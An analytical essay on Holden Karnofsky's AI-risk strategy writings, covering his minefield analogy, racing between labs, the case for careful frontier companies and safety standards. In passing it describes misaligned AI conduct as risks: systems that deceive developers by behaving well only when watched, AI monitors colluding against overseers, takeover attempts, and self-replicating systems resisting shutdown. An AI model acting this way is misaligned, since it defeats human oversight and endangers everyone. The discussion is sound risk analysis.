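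A careful company doesn't necessarily have to be in first place, because it may be enough for careful companies and governments together to be stronger than everyone else. But Karnofsky thought they would probably need powerful AI of their own to achieve that. If they all stopped developing AI, the incautious actors would likely end up with the more powerful systems.

Cautious actors therefore have to go fast enough that other people's AI can't overpower them, and slowly enough that they don't cause the disaster themselves. There may be no such speed. If alignment is very hard and rivals are close, even the slowest speed that keeps up with them may be unsafe. Karnofsky asked in his subtitle whether there was a safe course. He didn't claim to have found one, but he described six kinds of action that might help.

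### Finding a safe path and warning others

The first kind of action is alignment, which Karnofsky compared to charting a safe path through the minefield. Developers could build limited AI systems without dangerously ambitious aims and use them for research on making later systems safer. They could have some AI systems check the work of others, taking care that the systems don't cooperate against the people in charge. They could also study what happens inside a system, which Karnofsky called digital neuroscience, to try to detect dangerous aims that its behaviour doesn't reveal.

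Commercial pressure produces some alignment work but not necessarily enough of the right kind. When a system does something harmful in a test, its developers can train it to stop, but they may only teach it to behave well when people are in a position to punish it. A company could sell such a system for years without noticing anything wrong. Karnofsky named this the King Lear problem, after Shakespeare's king, who learned what two of his daughters were like only after giving them his kingdom.

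In the companion piece about aligning Magma's AI, Karnofsky suggested that even a small increase in the chance of being caught might make deception much less attractive to an AI system. The developer could impose especially severe penalties for the kinds that are hardest to detect. The two forecasters who assessed Magma weren't convinced.

Suppose honest work earns an AI system a reward of 1, and successful deception earns 2. If the developers catch half of all deception, a penalty of 2 deters it by lowering its average reward to 0. If they think they catch half but really catch 5 per cent, deception earns 1.8 on average, which is still more than honest work, and only a penalty of more than 18 would deter it. But with a penalty that large, if they also mistook honest work for deception 6 per cent of the time, the system would do better by refusing to work. Severe penalties therefore help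 only if developers know how often they miss deception and very rarely punish honest work. The example also assumes that the system cares about its reward, which a misaligned system may not.

Threat assessment, the second kind of action, means measuring the danger and showing it to other people, which in the minefield picture is alerting others to the mines. Ordinary use may not reveal that a system is misaligned, so Karnofsky suggested building AI systems specially to audit others, and deliberately training some to show dangerous patterns while they are still too weak to do much harm. Researchers might even alter a system's internal state so that it seems to the system that it has a chance to take over the world, and see whether it tries.

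Good evidence of danger could persuade incautious actors to slow down. Evidence that the danger was low would help too, because careful developers could then move faster and would be more likely to lead. Threat assessment is therefore useful to people who disagree about the size of the risk. It would be much less useful if only companies that wanted to sell the system measured the danger.

### Companies A and B

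The third kind of action is avoiding races, which Karnofsky explained with an example of two companies. Company A is close to building very powerful AI and would love to go slowly, but it worries that Company B would then get there first and be less careful. B might endanger the world or, if its AI turned out to be safe, beat A. Company B would also love to go slowly but has the same worry about A, so they race. The same thing could happen between two countries.

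The companies might escape through a deal, from sharing safety research to a full merger. In the September scenario, Karnofsky also suggested that they could own shares in each other. Each would then gain from the other's success, which would lower their enmity in the terms of the 2013 race model. He expected deals to become easier once one company was clearly likely to lead. His impression in 2022 was that companies disagreed radically about which of them would matter in the long run, so they would have struggled to agree on what each side's cooperation was worth.

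Markets wouldn't by themselves produce agreements between rivals to hold back products, and competition law is another obstacle because authorities exist partly to stop such agreements. Karnofsky warned that companies would have to design any cooperation carefully to stay within the law.

The story of A and B describes only part of the problem, because it has no incautious actors. Both companies take the danger seriously, and each is wrong about the other. A trustworthy agreement would solve their problem, but it wouldn't stop a Company C that doesn't believe in the danger and is happy to race.

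In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky rejected the idea that AI development was a race that everyone secretly wanted to slow down. He said some developers didn't believe in the risks, and others might be willing to accept them. If most developers are like this, then evidence, laws and safer technology matter more than deals between companies that already agree.

### Sharing information and keeping secrets

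Selective information sharing, the fourth kind of action, is meant to stop incautious actors from catching up. Karnofsky thought cautious actors should share some things with everyone, some only with people they trust and some with nobody. Effective safety techniques should go to everyone, because they make even a careless developer's system less dangerous. Demonstrations of what the latest systems can do may need to be limited to trusted people. They can convince people that the danger is real, but they can also excite a rival or show it which abilities to aim for.

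A system's weights, the numbers that training produces, belong in the last group. The code used to train an AI system may be fairly simple, but training is expensive. Anyone who steals the weights gets a working copy without paying for the training or going through the owner's safety checks, so a theft could erase a year's lead in an afternoon. Ordinary commercial security might not be enough, because some of the likely thieves work for governments.

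The groups overlap in practice, because an explanation of why a system is dangerous may help someone build it, and research that makes AI more reliable may also make it more capable. Publishing everything, as a university might, would help the incautious, but publishing nothing would keep safety methods from people who need them. Karnofsky expected companies to be clumsy at first in deciding what to publish, and wanted them to start practising.

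Hiding an impressive system may stop an incautious rival from speeding up, but it can also make it harder for cautious companies to hold back together, as in Fudenberg and Koh's later model. Karnofsky didn't discuss this drawback here. His September suggestion that companies set up ways to share sensitive information with trusted competitors would help with it, provided they could agree on whom to trust.

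### Monitoring and defensive deployment

The fifth kind of action is global monitoring, which means noticing people who are about to step on mines and stopping them. Karnofsky hoped that company promises based on tests for dangerous AI would gradually turn into laws and treaties. Governments could then look for dangerous projects, including ones abroad. The United States already watches other countries, without their permission, for signs that they are developing nuclear weapons. It might do the same for AI projects that use huge amounts of computing power and whose developers disclose nothing about their safety practices.

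If monitoring worked reliably, careful developers would no longer need to fear that someone less careful would take their place. Partial monitoring would still provide more time. But governments would need to know what to look for. Large computing projects are fairly visible, but the ambiguity that makes AI dangerous would also make it hard to prove that a particular project had to stop. Karnofsky accepted that in an emergency, governments might have to take drastic action based on limited information.

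The last kind of action is defensive deployment, or staying ahead in the race. Developers should hold back a system until it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe and then deploy it urgently. A safe system can help with all the other kinds of action by doing alignment research, producing demonstrations of danger and improving the security that protects its own weights. Two companies might also agree to let their AI systems inspect each other's projects and report only signs of danger, so they could verify a deal without revealing their secrets.

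Safe AI could also make the world harder to attack. If many organisations use it to find and repair security flaws, a misaligned system of similar ability has fewer flaws to exploit. The misaligned system also has more trouble making money and finding allies when it competes with equally capable safe systems.

Defensive deployment most clearly separates Karnofsky's advice from simple caution, and it is the easiest part to misuse. A company can follow both "deploy only when it's safe" and "deploy quickly once it's safe" only if it knows when its system is safe. Karnofsky acknowledged in a footnote that the decision to deploy depends on information that is hard to assess, and that a developer could easily be biased towards thinking its own systems are safer than everyone else's.

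### If safety needs only 10 per cent more effort

Karnofsky thought the danger would remain even if alignment were easy. He imagined a case in which building safe, powerful AI takes only about 10 per cent more effort than building the dangerous kind. He still found this situation nerve-wracking, because so many developers might try to build powerful AI, and some might not make the extra effort.

If each of 20 developers has a 95 per cent chance of making the extra effort, whatever the others do, the chance that all 20 make it is only about 36 per cent. One failure is enough for a global catastrophe if a single dangerous system can cause one and nobody can contain it. This is why Karnofsky put so much weight on actions aimed at other people's AI.

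Many of those actions go beyond what a normal company would do. Shareholders could sue an ordinary corporation for refusing to deploy a profitable system, even if it refused because the system might cause a global catastrophe. Karnofsky therefore wanted AI companies to set up boards and legal structures that would allow their leaders to give up profit for the good of humanity, and to choose leaders who would do so. In 2022, he thought the world was very far from having enough decision-makers who understood the danger and were prepared to act on it.

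### How well the image fits

Karnofsky specified that a single mine in his minefield is big enough to endanger all the racers. This gives every developer a selfish reason to care about its rivals' safety and to give them its best safety methods. It also means that nobody can learn from a competitor's fatal mistake, as they could in a real minefield, where a mine injures the people near it and shows everyone else where it was. The image has no obvious place for smaller accidents that could serve as warnings, although deliberate demonstrations of danger are an attempt to provide such warnings without an accident.

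The hidden mines represent ambiguity, but buried mines stay where they are however people search for them. AI developers partly create the danger themselves through how they train a system, and they may hide it further when they train the system to pass their tests. Two companies could therefore reach the same level of capability, one with a safe system and the other with a system that could cause a disaster.

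Karnofsky originally described alignment as removing mines from the minefield. Ted Sanders, who read a draft, suggested describing it as charting a safe path instead. This fits better because removing a mine protects everyone who comes later, while a safe way to build AI protects only the developers who use it and the people they can defend.

The image is less helpful in explaining why anyone should want to be ahead. Someone at the front of a real minefield can't do much about the people behind, whereas a leading AI developer might be able to, if its safe systems can protect the world from other people's dangerous ones. The benefits of a lead therefore depend on defence being feasible, an assumption built into the picture of a race. Someone who thinks a single misaligned system could defeat any number of safe ones should put much less value on having a careful company in front, and much more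 on stopping dangerous projects before they finish.

The image also assumes that everyone is already in the minefield. Grace (2022) argued the same day, in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, that people who fear such machines should at least consider trying to stop anyone from building them while the danger remains unclear. Karnofsky's global monitoring could serve that purpose, but in his essay it is mainly a way to stop particular dangerous projects while careful developers continue.

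The division into cautious and incautious actors also treats caution as a fixed trait. Karnofsky offered it as a simplification, and some of his own advice assumes that actors can change, since threat assessment is supposed to persuade incautious ones to be careful. Cautious actors can also become less careful. Companies A and B both take the danger very seriously, so both count as cautious under his definition, yet fear makes them race. Taking the risk seriously doesn't protect anyone unless the company also acts carefully.

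Careful behaviour doesn't guarantee a safer system. The two forecasters pointed out that alignment involves luck, since a company may happen to rely on a line of research that doesn't work. They imagined one company with a 10 per cent chance of producing a well-aligned system and a less careful one with a 4 per cent chance. When the first company tests its system, the results will usually lower its estimate, because the system is much more likely to be misaligned than aligned. In more than half of cases, the company would then put its chance below 4 per cent and should prefer to let its less careful rival try.

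In a more moderate example, one company puts a third more resources into alignment than the other and has a test that halves its uncertainty. There is still about a 30 per cent chance that, after the test, the first company would expect a better future from its rival's AI than from its own. The forecasters therefore suggested that leading companies agree in advance to deploy whichever system is best aligned, no matter who built it. They recognised that this might not be feasible if less careful developers sped up in the meantime. But it avoids a weakness in Karnofsky's division, which can lead people to assume that the more careful company's AI is safer.

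### Who decides which actors are cautious

Karnofsky did not specify in either text how confident a developer must be before it deploys a system, or how to choose between the six kinds of action when there isn't time for all of them. He left these decisions to whoever has to act because he thought the right priorities would depend too much on the details of the situation. That is probably true, but it also means that two companies could sincerely follow his advice and do very different things.

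The most important gap is that Karnofsky explicitly left open, in the September scenario, how Magma and IAIA would decide which actors were cautious enough to trust. Many other decisions depend on that judgment. Cautious companies get access to sensitive research and help with their safety work, while incautious ones face pressure to change and, in an emergency, government action to shut them down. Trusting a careless developer by mistake gives it dangerous information, and treating a careful one as incautious makes it an enemy and gives it a reason to hurry.

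The companies themselves are poorly placed to make this decision. Each knows more about its own good intentions than about anyone else's, and each gains if people regard it as the careful one. Company A and Company B would each call itself cautious and doubt the other. Past behaviour offers some evidence, such as whether a company has ever delayed a valuable product for safety, but outsiders may not know about the delay or may suspect another reason for it.

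In the scenario, an independent agency can inspect both companies and has earned their trust. No such agency existed in 2022, so developers who accepted Karnofsky's picture had to judge themselves and their competitors.

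## The case for a careful company at the frontier, 2023

In his December essay, Karnofsky wrote about careful actors as a group, without arguing that any particular company should stay in the race or that any particular researcher should work for one. He made that narrower case in 2023, with many reservations. Anthropic and OpenAI also published their reasons for building frontier models while warning that future models might cause a catastrophe.

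### The argument in steps

Put together from these writings, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. If a careful company stays out, other developers will build transformative AI anyway, and not much later. The minefield picture assumes this.
2. Some of those developers are incautious, and a misaligned system from any one of them could be a catastrophe for everyone. This also comes from the minefield picture.
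3. Careful actors need powerful AI of their own to contain the incautious ones. The minefield picture includes this too, but only for careful companies and governments taken together.
4. A company at or near the frontier can do useful things that it couldn't do from further back, such as safety research on the most capable models. This is an addition.
5. One more company at the frontier hardly speeds up AI development. This is an addition, and critics later disputed it.
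6. The company is more careful than its rivals and will stay that way when caution becomes expensive. This is an addition as well, because the minefield picture contains careful actors but gives no way to identify them.
7. The danger the company creates is smaller than the danger it removes. Karnofsky's picture supplies the comparison, between action risk and inaction risk, but not the result.
8. Therefore a careful company should stay competitive.

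The weakest step in the argument is from the group to the single company. Even if careful developers need to be stronger than incautious ones, it doesn't follow that they need one more company. If they are already strong enough, a newcomer adds little besides its own risk, and if they are hopelessly behind, it may not help either. A newcomer matters most when the two groups are close in strength, and nobody in 2023 could say whether they were.

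The company's usefulness is also in some tension with its supposedly small effect on speed. A company important enough to change how the whole industry behaves can probably also change how fast the industry moves.

### The tightrope between success and caution

In February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release, Karnofsky published his advice to the leading developers in *What AI companies can do today to help with the most important century*. He wrote that a careful company also has to raise money, recruit good people and remain able to build cutting-edge systems, so it must constantly balance success against caution. Most of the piece is about caution, because he expected companies to focus on success by default.

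He warned companies against hype. He thought the world would be better off if transformative AI took longer to arrive, because alignment research and strong security were at a very early stage, and too much money arriving too fast might create many incautious companies. By default, he thought, the fewer "flashy demos and breakthrough papers" a company put out, the better. He saw at least a 10 per cent chance that transformative AI would arrive within ten years, in which case the lost time would matter a great deal.

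Some people told Karnofsky that it was already too late to avoid hype. He disagreed, because public attention moves on quickly and investment still had a lot of room to grow. Others thought hype would help society understand what was coming. He feared that most people would learn only that AI was powerful and scary, and would conclude that people like themselves should be the ones to build it.

That conclusion is uncomfortably close to the case for a careful company, which also starts from the danger of AI and ends with the right people building it. The difference is whether the builders really are more careful, so the case depends heavily on that premise.

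Karnofsky was not certain that acceleration was bad, and he listed some arguments for it in a footnote. Someone who likes today's balance of power between countries might want transformative AI to arrive before the balance gets worse. Later arrival might also make the transition more abrupt, because more computers would be available to run copies of the first powerful systems. And a company might speed up the whole field a little to improve its own chances of leading it. He called this last argument valid, which is why he described a tightrope and didn't simply tell companies to slow down.

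Much of his advice was meant to help developers make sacrifices later. A developer could make its leaders less bound to shareholders by becoming a public benefit corporation, a legal form that gives directors more freedom to consider society's interests, or by putting a non-profit in control, as OpenAI had done. It could choose investors and employees who would accept giving up a very profitable product. It could decide in advance when it would stop training more powerful models, whom it would tell if it thought it had built a dangerous one, and what it would do with AI able to do most human work.

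Karnofsky suggested that companies make public or internal commitments about such decisions, but thought these should generally be non-binding because the future is too hard to predict in detail. He hoped the commitments would still make companies more likely to make the right decision when it conflicted with profit. However, non-binding commitments give dishonest companies the same flexibility that honest ones need.

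He also offered a test for decisions that companies say are for the benefit of humanity: "Could this same decision be justified by just wanting to commercialize successfully?" Training a model to avoid toxic language is weak evidence of that motive, because customers want it anyway. He pointed out that even safety work done for publicity is encouraging in one way, since it means enough people care about the risk to make the publicity worthwhile.

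The test also applies to the careful-company argument. Any ambitious AI company wants to be at the frontier, so being there is not evidence that a company is careful.

### What Karnofsky hoped a careful lab would do

Karnofsky returned to the subject in June 2023 in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction*. A "successful, careful AI lab" was one of the four kinds of work he recommended, alongside alignment research, standards and monitoring, and information security. He meant a company that was at least moderately competitive and substantially more concerned about alignment than its peers. Even a company like that, well short of first place, could bring four benefits:

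- It could make a lot of money and use it to support alignment research and other safety work.
- It could develop good practices in areas such as governance and the protection of model weights. Other companies would then copy them, which is much easier than experimenting with their own.
- People worried about alignment could gain experience and credibility there, and become influential later in government or at other companies.
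- It could have a fairly small effect on the speed and hype of AI development by never releasing anything more advanced than other companies had already released. Karnofsky thought it could still make big profits.

A rule against releasing the most advanced model is attractive because outsiders can roughly check it. But it covers only releases, so a company could follow it and still train more advanced models in private, publish research that helps competitors, or draw more investment into the field. The company would also be strongly tempted to break the rule as soon as it had the best model.

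In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Karnofsky added that a frontier company would be one of the first places to look for people who could design tests of dangerous AI. The company could also influence how governments regulate AI, because politicians and the public would take its warnings seriously.

The bigger hope was that the company would be several months ahead of everyone else when AI systems reached roughly human ability. It could then run large numbers of them as safety researchers. Karnofsky told Wiblin that a few months might be enough for the equivalent of thousands of years of human work on alignment. As a rough illustration, 10,000 copies, each working at the speed of one person, would do about 3,300 years of work in four months. If that research failed to make more powerful AI safe, the systems might at least produce convincing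 demonstrations of the danger.

He admitted that there was "a lot to hate about this idea". It leaves the hardest problem until the world is changing extremely fast, then gives much of the work to systems that people may not yet have good reason to trust. More researcher-years also don't necessarily bring more progress if the work depends on slow experiments or nobody can check the results. But he thought it might work if the systems could not yet undermine the people using them, or had no goal of doing so.

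The lead would help only if the company used it for safety work. Karnofsky mentioned that a company might instead use very powerful AI first to build even more capable systems or to sell products. A company whose closest rival is a few months behind will feel pressure to do both, even if its leaders wanted the lead for safety research.

This hope conflicts with the rule about releases. To gain the lead, the company has to build a more advanced system than anyone else's, but it has to keep that system mostly to itself to avoid spurring on its rivals. That secrecy would bring back the trust problem in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

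Scott Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, reconstructed an argument for building such a lead instead of slowing down immediately. Suppose the "good people" are two years ahead. If they pause for two years now, alignment researchers get two more years to study fairly weak models. If they pause just before dangerous AI appears, researchers can spend those two years studying models that resemble the dangerous ones, which should teach them more. On this argument, the good people should go at full speed now and be cautious later.

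Alexander said he was guessing at what AI companies thought, and he doubted that the plan would work. DeepMind once believed it was establishing a lead, but OpenAI caught up. Google, Facebook and Anthropic then had language models comparable to OpenAI's within months. OpenAI's lead seems to have lasted several months, so a company could still have a lead of that length at the critical time. But these examples make it risky for a company to justify years of racing by the lead it expects to have at the end. The plan also requires a company that has competed hard to change its behaviour when the prize is largest.

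### Anthropic's and OpenAI's own reasons

In March 2023, Anthropic's main reason for building frontier models was that safety research needs them, which had little to do with careless rivals. Anthropic argued that large models differ from small ones in ways that are hard to predict, and that some of the most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods, including one in which AI systems debate each other while a person judges, can work only with large models. Researchers also have to test how well a method works as models grow, and if very capable models are dangerous, researchers will probably need such models to prove it.

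Anthropic said that renting access to another company's model would not be enough, because researchers who study a model's internal workings or change its training need to develop it themselves. The company also wanted to be able to build new safety research into real products quickly.

How much this work could achieve depends on how hard alignment is, and Anthropic considered three possibilities. If alignment is easy, catastrophe is unlikely whatever Anthropic does, and its research mostly brings the benefits of AI sooner. If alignment is difficult but possible, Anthropic could find safe training methods and spread them. If alignment is practically impossible, Anthropic's job would be to collect the evidence and warn the world so that it could stop dangerous AI. Success would then mean arguing against the technology the company was set up to build, which its investors might find hard to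 accept.

Anthropic acknowledged that research meant to make AI safe might accelerate dangerous technology, and called its strategy a balancing act, much like Karnofsky's tightrope. It wrote that it might prefer a transition that took centuries instead of years, but had to prepare for what it expected to happen. This is the closest it came to arguing that others will build transformative AI anyway.

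Safety researchers' need for access to a capable model is a reason to build one, but it doesn't justify all of Anthropic's strategy, because research doesn't require millions of customers. Anthropic used Claude for research for months before selling it. But a company also needs money to train the next, more expensive model. Once it relies on sales or investors for that money, the argument depends much more on the premise that it can stay careful under commercial pressure.

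Alexander also reported that the alignment researchers he had talked to already had plenty to work on with existing models. They might do better work with more advanced ones, but not overwhelmingly better. One thought that the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on. This is informal evidence from unnamed people, but it suggests that safety research can remain useful some distance behind the frontier.

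Andy Matuschak, in his notes on *Core views on AI safety*, found Anthropic's explanation unpersuasive because the company hadn't discussed the incentives of its founders, funders and employees, all of whom would have strong reasons to accelerate. Anthropic also hadn't explained how its actions would affect other companies, or why they would pay attention to its safety research. The minefield picture leaves these premises open, and a general commitment to balance doesn't settle them.

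OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman, two weeks before Anthropic's statement. Altman wrote that the possible benefits of AGI were so great that stopping its development forever was neither possible nor desirable. OpenAI wanted to release a series of increasingly powerful systems so that people and governments could adapt gradually and correct mistakes while the stakes were fairly low. Like Anthropic, it claimed a benefit to research, saying its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

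Altman treated other developers mainly as possible partners. He cited the promise in OpenAI's charter to help a careful rival. He thought AGI projects might need to coordinate a slowdown at critical moments, and suggested that the most advanced ones might eventually agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models. He said OpenAI would change its plans significantly if the dangers of releasing systems, including speeding up an unsafe race, outweighed the benefits.

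Alexander thought OpenAI was releasing systems much too fast for the gradual adaptation it said it wanted. A company that really wanted this would release one system, wait until society had adjusted and researchers had learned what they could, and only then release the next. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February and planned to announce GPT-4 within a few months.

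Karnofsky, Anthropic and OpenAI all thought that safety-minded developers should work with very capable models, but that this work could also increase the danger. They differed over speed and publicity. Karnofsky wanted transformative AI to arrive later and wanted companies to avoid impressive demonstrations. Anthropic mostly kept its capabilities research private. OpenAI wanted people to use AI widely, and Altman wrote that many at the company thought it safest for AGI to come soon and then improve slowly. They expected that if AGI came soon, developers could coordinate more easily and there would be less unused computing power that could suddenly make AGI much more capable.

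The evidence doesn't establish that Karnofsky's analogy influenced the two companies. Neither statement uses the image of a minefield, and both companies were building frontier models before he published it. In the acknowledgements of *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a copy of the post on the Alignment Forum, Altman thanked several people for reviewing a draft, including Karnofsky, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Nate Soares, who is much more pessimistic about alignment. The acknowledgements don't show what Altman changed or why.

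Alexander wondered whether it was a coincidence that Karnofsky's advice to AI companies had appeared in the same week as Altman's post. He called his theory about the post's origin "total guesswork". The influence could also have gone the other way, since Karnofsky had close ties to both companies. People who had discussed these problems with each other for years could easily reach similar conclusions without drawing on any one text.

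### Judging a company's leaders

Karnofsky called helping an AI company the trickiest item in his playbook and the one with the highest downside. A company at the frontier can do almost unlimited harm, and he thought it was hard to tell reliably whether its leaders would do such harm. Until AI systems become dangerous enough to threaten everyone, leaders can nearly always argue that the company should move fast and raise money now so that it can do good later. Sincere and insincere leaders would both say this and might behave identically for years.

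He concluded that anyone who helps a company stay in the race needs to have judged its leaders well. He saw no failsafe way to do that, but he thought it was possible to get it roughly right. He considered the conventional wisdom of 2023 about which companies were relatively good actors informative and not wildly off. In the July interview, he refused to recommend a company, partly because of his conflict of interest, and said his general support for the idea was "not a ringing endorsement".

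Good governance might reduce the need for personal trust, but governance can change. Altman's post cited OpenAI's controlling non-profit and its cap on investors' returns as protection against reckless deployment. In October 2025, OpenAI added a note saying that the post's information about the company's structure was out of date. Someone who joined in 2023 because of that structure also had to judge whether to trust the people who could later change it.

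Karnofsky also answered the objection that joining an AI company means becoming part of the problem. He agreed that a world where lots of people joined AI companies seemed worse than one where hardly anyone did. But he thought the second world wasn't a realistic option, because most of the people pushing AI forward didn't believe in the danger or didn't care about it, and would carry on whatever worried people decided. He therefore thought an individual should weigh the good of joining against the slight acceleration it caused.

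This is a fair reply to someone who thinks a single resignation would slow the field. It is weaker when applied to a whole company of people who do worry about the danger, because their combined decisions can have a much larger effect than any one person's. Karnofsky later joined Anthropic, and by July 2025, according to Wiblin's summary of their conversation, he was arguing that the company was successfully walking a "thin line".

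### When deployment lowers the total risk

Even a company with trustworthy leaders has to decide whether to deploy a system that might be dangerous. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that if the company holds its system back, its rivals have a 16 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the company deploys the system, the system itself has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, but it also halves the rivals' risk to 8 per cent, perhaps by repairing security flaws that a misaligned AI could use.

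If the two risks are independent, the chance of avoiding both is 0.95 × 0.92, or 87.4 per cent. The total risk is therefore 12.6 per cent, which is less than 16 per cent, so the company should deploy.

Now suppose the company has misjudged its system, and its own risk is really 10 per cent. The total becomes 1 − (0.90 × 0.92), or 17.2 per cent, so the company should have held back. The break-even point is the value of the company's own risk, a, at which both choices are equally dangerous:

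(1 − a) × 0.92 = 0.84, so a ≈ 8.7%.

The company also has to estimate how dangerous its rivals are, and two fairly small errors can reverse the answer when neither would do so alone:

| Company's own risk | Rivals' risk if it holds back | Total risk if it deploys | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16% | 12.6% | Deploy |
| 7% | 16% | 14.4% | Deploy |
| 5% | 12% | 10.7% | Deploy |
| 7% | 12% | 12.6% | Hold back |
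| 10% | 16% | 17.2% | Hold back |

How much the system reduces the rivals' risk matters just as much. If it cuts their 16 per cent risk by only a quarter, the total risk with deployment is 16.4 per cent, even if the company is right that its own system carries a 5 per cent risk.

Karnofsky's December footnote described a bias towards thinking one's own systems safer than other people's. A company with this bias is likely to underestimate its own risk and overestimate its rivals'. Both errors favour deployment, so the company needs something like the high bar he had asked for in *Nearcast-based "deployment problem" analysis*. In the example, a company that suspects it may be underestimating its own risk by half should deploy only if its estimate is below about 4.3 per cent. An estimate of 5 per cent would then be too high, although it would justify deployment under the simple calculation.

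The example leaves out a third choice, waiting to test the system further. Waiting is often sensible if the tests will show whether the company's own risk is closer to 5 or 10 per cent and no rival is about to deploy. It makes less sense if the tests can't detect the kind of misalignment that worries the company.

It also leaves out other careful companies. In the July 2023 interview, Wiblin pointed out that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each had people who wanted it to lead, and that all three couldn't lead at once. If people who worry about AI help all three, they may speed up the race without giving the safest company an advantage. Karnofsky agreed that the situation was really tough, but replied that all three might be better than the alternatives. He added that if 60 per cent of these people chose one company, 30 per cent another and 10 per cent the last, their choices might still favour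 the better one on balance.

His reply is strongest if adding another careful company always helps, but in the example it doesn't. Suppose three careful companies each deploy a system that carries a 5 per cent risk, and each system halves the remaining risk from careless rivals. The rivals' risk falls from 16 to 2 per cent, but the three companies' own risks bring the total back to almost exactly 16 per cent. Each company could truthfully say that its system would make the world safer if no other careful company deployed one. But once the first has deployed, the second would reduce the total risk more by withholding its own system and helping the first, which is close to what OpenAI promised in its charter.

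## What the picture implied for safety standards, 2022 to 2026

A careful company can hold back its own system, but it can't make others do the same. A safety standard that every developer had to meet would ease this problem, because nobody could get ahead by skipping precautions. But if only the careful developers follow the standard, it may put the careless ones ahead.

The 2013 race game gives a rough estimate of this effect. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader can be sure of staying ahead only if it lowers its safety level to 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If a rule, which the original game doesn't have, required both teams to keep a safety level of at least 0.8, the follower couldn't cut its precautions far enough to overtake. The leader could then choose total safety, which would eliminate the risk.

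If only the leader has to obey the rule, the follower overtakes by choosing a safety level just below 0.6. The leader loses, but the chance of disaster is about 40 per cent, half what it was with no rule. A one-sided rule works this well only because the follower fears a disaster as much as the leader does. A follower that ignored the danger, like Karnofsky's incautious actors, would take no precautions, win the race and cause the disaster.

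| Who must meet the minimum | Risk if the follower fears disaster | Risk if the follower ignores the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80% | 80% |
| Only the leader | 40% | 100% |
| Both teams | 0% | 0% |

The case against a one-sided standard depends on who the rivals are and on the assumption that someone can measure a developer's safety level. Nobody can do that for real AI systems, so Karnofsky started with tests.

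### From tests to enforcement abroad

In December 2022, Karnofsky sketched a path in which people first develop a reasonable set of tests for whether an AI system might be dangerous. The leading companies then promise not to build or deploy any system that the tests show to be dangerous. He thought people inside a company would find it hard to break such a promise later. His example was Google's 2018 statement that it would not design or deploy AI for weapons. This precedent is weaker now because Google removed the pledge from its AI principles in February 2025.

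New companies would face some pressure to make the same promise, because refusing would put off potential employees and investors. Laws, treaties and monitoring of foreign projects would come later.

Two months later, in *What AI companies can do today to help*, Karnofsky changed the promise so that companies would hold back any system they couldn't convincingly show to be safe. This put the burden of proof on the developer. Because of the King Lear problem, a misaligned system might pass every test for danger, but its developer would still have to explain why passing was good evidence of safety. Karnofsky accepted that this left a lot of room for judgement, but he thought it would help a lot just to agree in advance that certain evidence was not good enough.

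*A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction* explained how voluntary standards can become law. They create work for people who write them, design tests and audit companies. When a government decides to regulate, it hires those people and copies their methods, because governments usually prefer to take over something that already works. The government might also give official auditors wide discretion to declare a system unsafe.

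The United States could then impose the standards on other countries, or block AI development there, using anything from the threat of sanctions to cyberattacks. Karnofsky thought people gave up on international standards too quickly because treaties are hard to agree on. The United States has enforced various things abroad without treaties or anyone's permission. This record is much less reassuring when the other country has nuclear weapons and its own advanced AI companies. A threat might also convince that country's government that AI is worth rushing to develop, a danger Karnofsky himself had raised in September 2022.

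### A sample standard on autonomous replication

The Playbook gives an example of a possible first standard, which applies to an AI system that seems able to do everything needed to replicate in the wild. Given access to its own weights, such a system could plausibly make thousands of copies of itself that control tens of millions of dollars, and withstand a few private companies' attempt to shut it down. The Alignment Research Center had looked for an early form of this ability in GPT-4.

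A company that follows the standard can't deploy such a system, or train significantly larger ones, until it has given strong assurances that the system is hard to steal and that it is aligned. For the first, reputable outsiders must have tried to break into the company's computers. For the second, the company must explain publicly why it believes the system is aligned, address the main reasons this is hard to judge, and allow time for comments. An external review might follow.

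Karnofsky deliberately imagined a weak standard. Either an auditor or the company itself might decide whether a system has the dangerous ability, and if the company decided, only the fear of whistleblowers would keep it honest. The company could also pick a lenient auditor, break the spirit of the rules, or abandon the standard as long as it said so.

Karnofsky still expected this to improve on the situation in 2023. Several top companies might sign up, some because they meant it and others because they expected regulation or wanted good publicity. Holding out would then start to look odd. He compared this to farm animal welfare campaigns, in which one company's pledge made it harder for the next to refuse. A company that scaled up a system it couldn't show to be safe would risk bad press and unhappy staff, so it might prefer to do its best with less capable models while it worked on alignment.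 Anyone who found a good way to show that a system was aligned could also expect to make a lot of money.

He agreed that any plausible standard would be "squishy/gameable", but thought gameable rules can still change behaviour a lot. He saw a serious risk that standards would slow the relatively cautious companies and let the others overtake them. But he thought the less cautious companies might have trouble attracting talented staff and customers, which would slow them down or lead them to adopt weaker standards that would still affect their speed. He also hoped that regulation would eventually cover everyone.

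The reply is least convincing about customers, since DALL·E 2's less restricted competitors had no trouble finding users. Researchers are scarcer and better informed than customers, so a careless company might well have more trouble hiring them. The reply gives reasons to expect a careless company to slow down somewhat without regulation, but not to stop.

### A compromise with people who don't want a pause

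Karnofsky would have preferred a stricter policy than company promises. In October 2023, in *We're Not Ready*, he put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10 and 90 per cent if developers built very advanced AI fairly soon and stayed on roughly the path they were on. If everyone shared his views, he wrote, there would be a global pause on making AI generally more capable and on building more of the hardware most useful for large training runs. He thought the pause, or a series of pauses with small steps forward between them, could plausibly last for decades.

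He was much less sure about a partial pause. Rules in only some countries might send researchers elsewhere. Hardware and algorithms might keep improving during a temporary ban on large training runs, so that progress would be extraordinarily fast when the ban ended or someone found a way around it. Badly designed rules might work as an honour system, in which the people most worried about AI stop developing it and everyone else carries on, as in the middle row of the table above.

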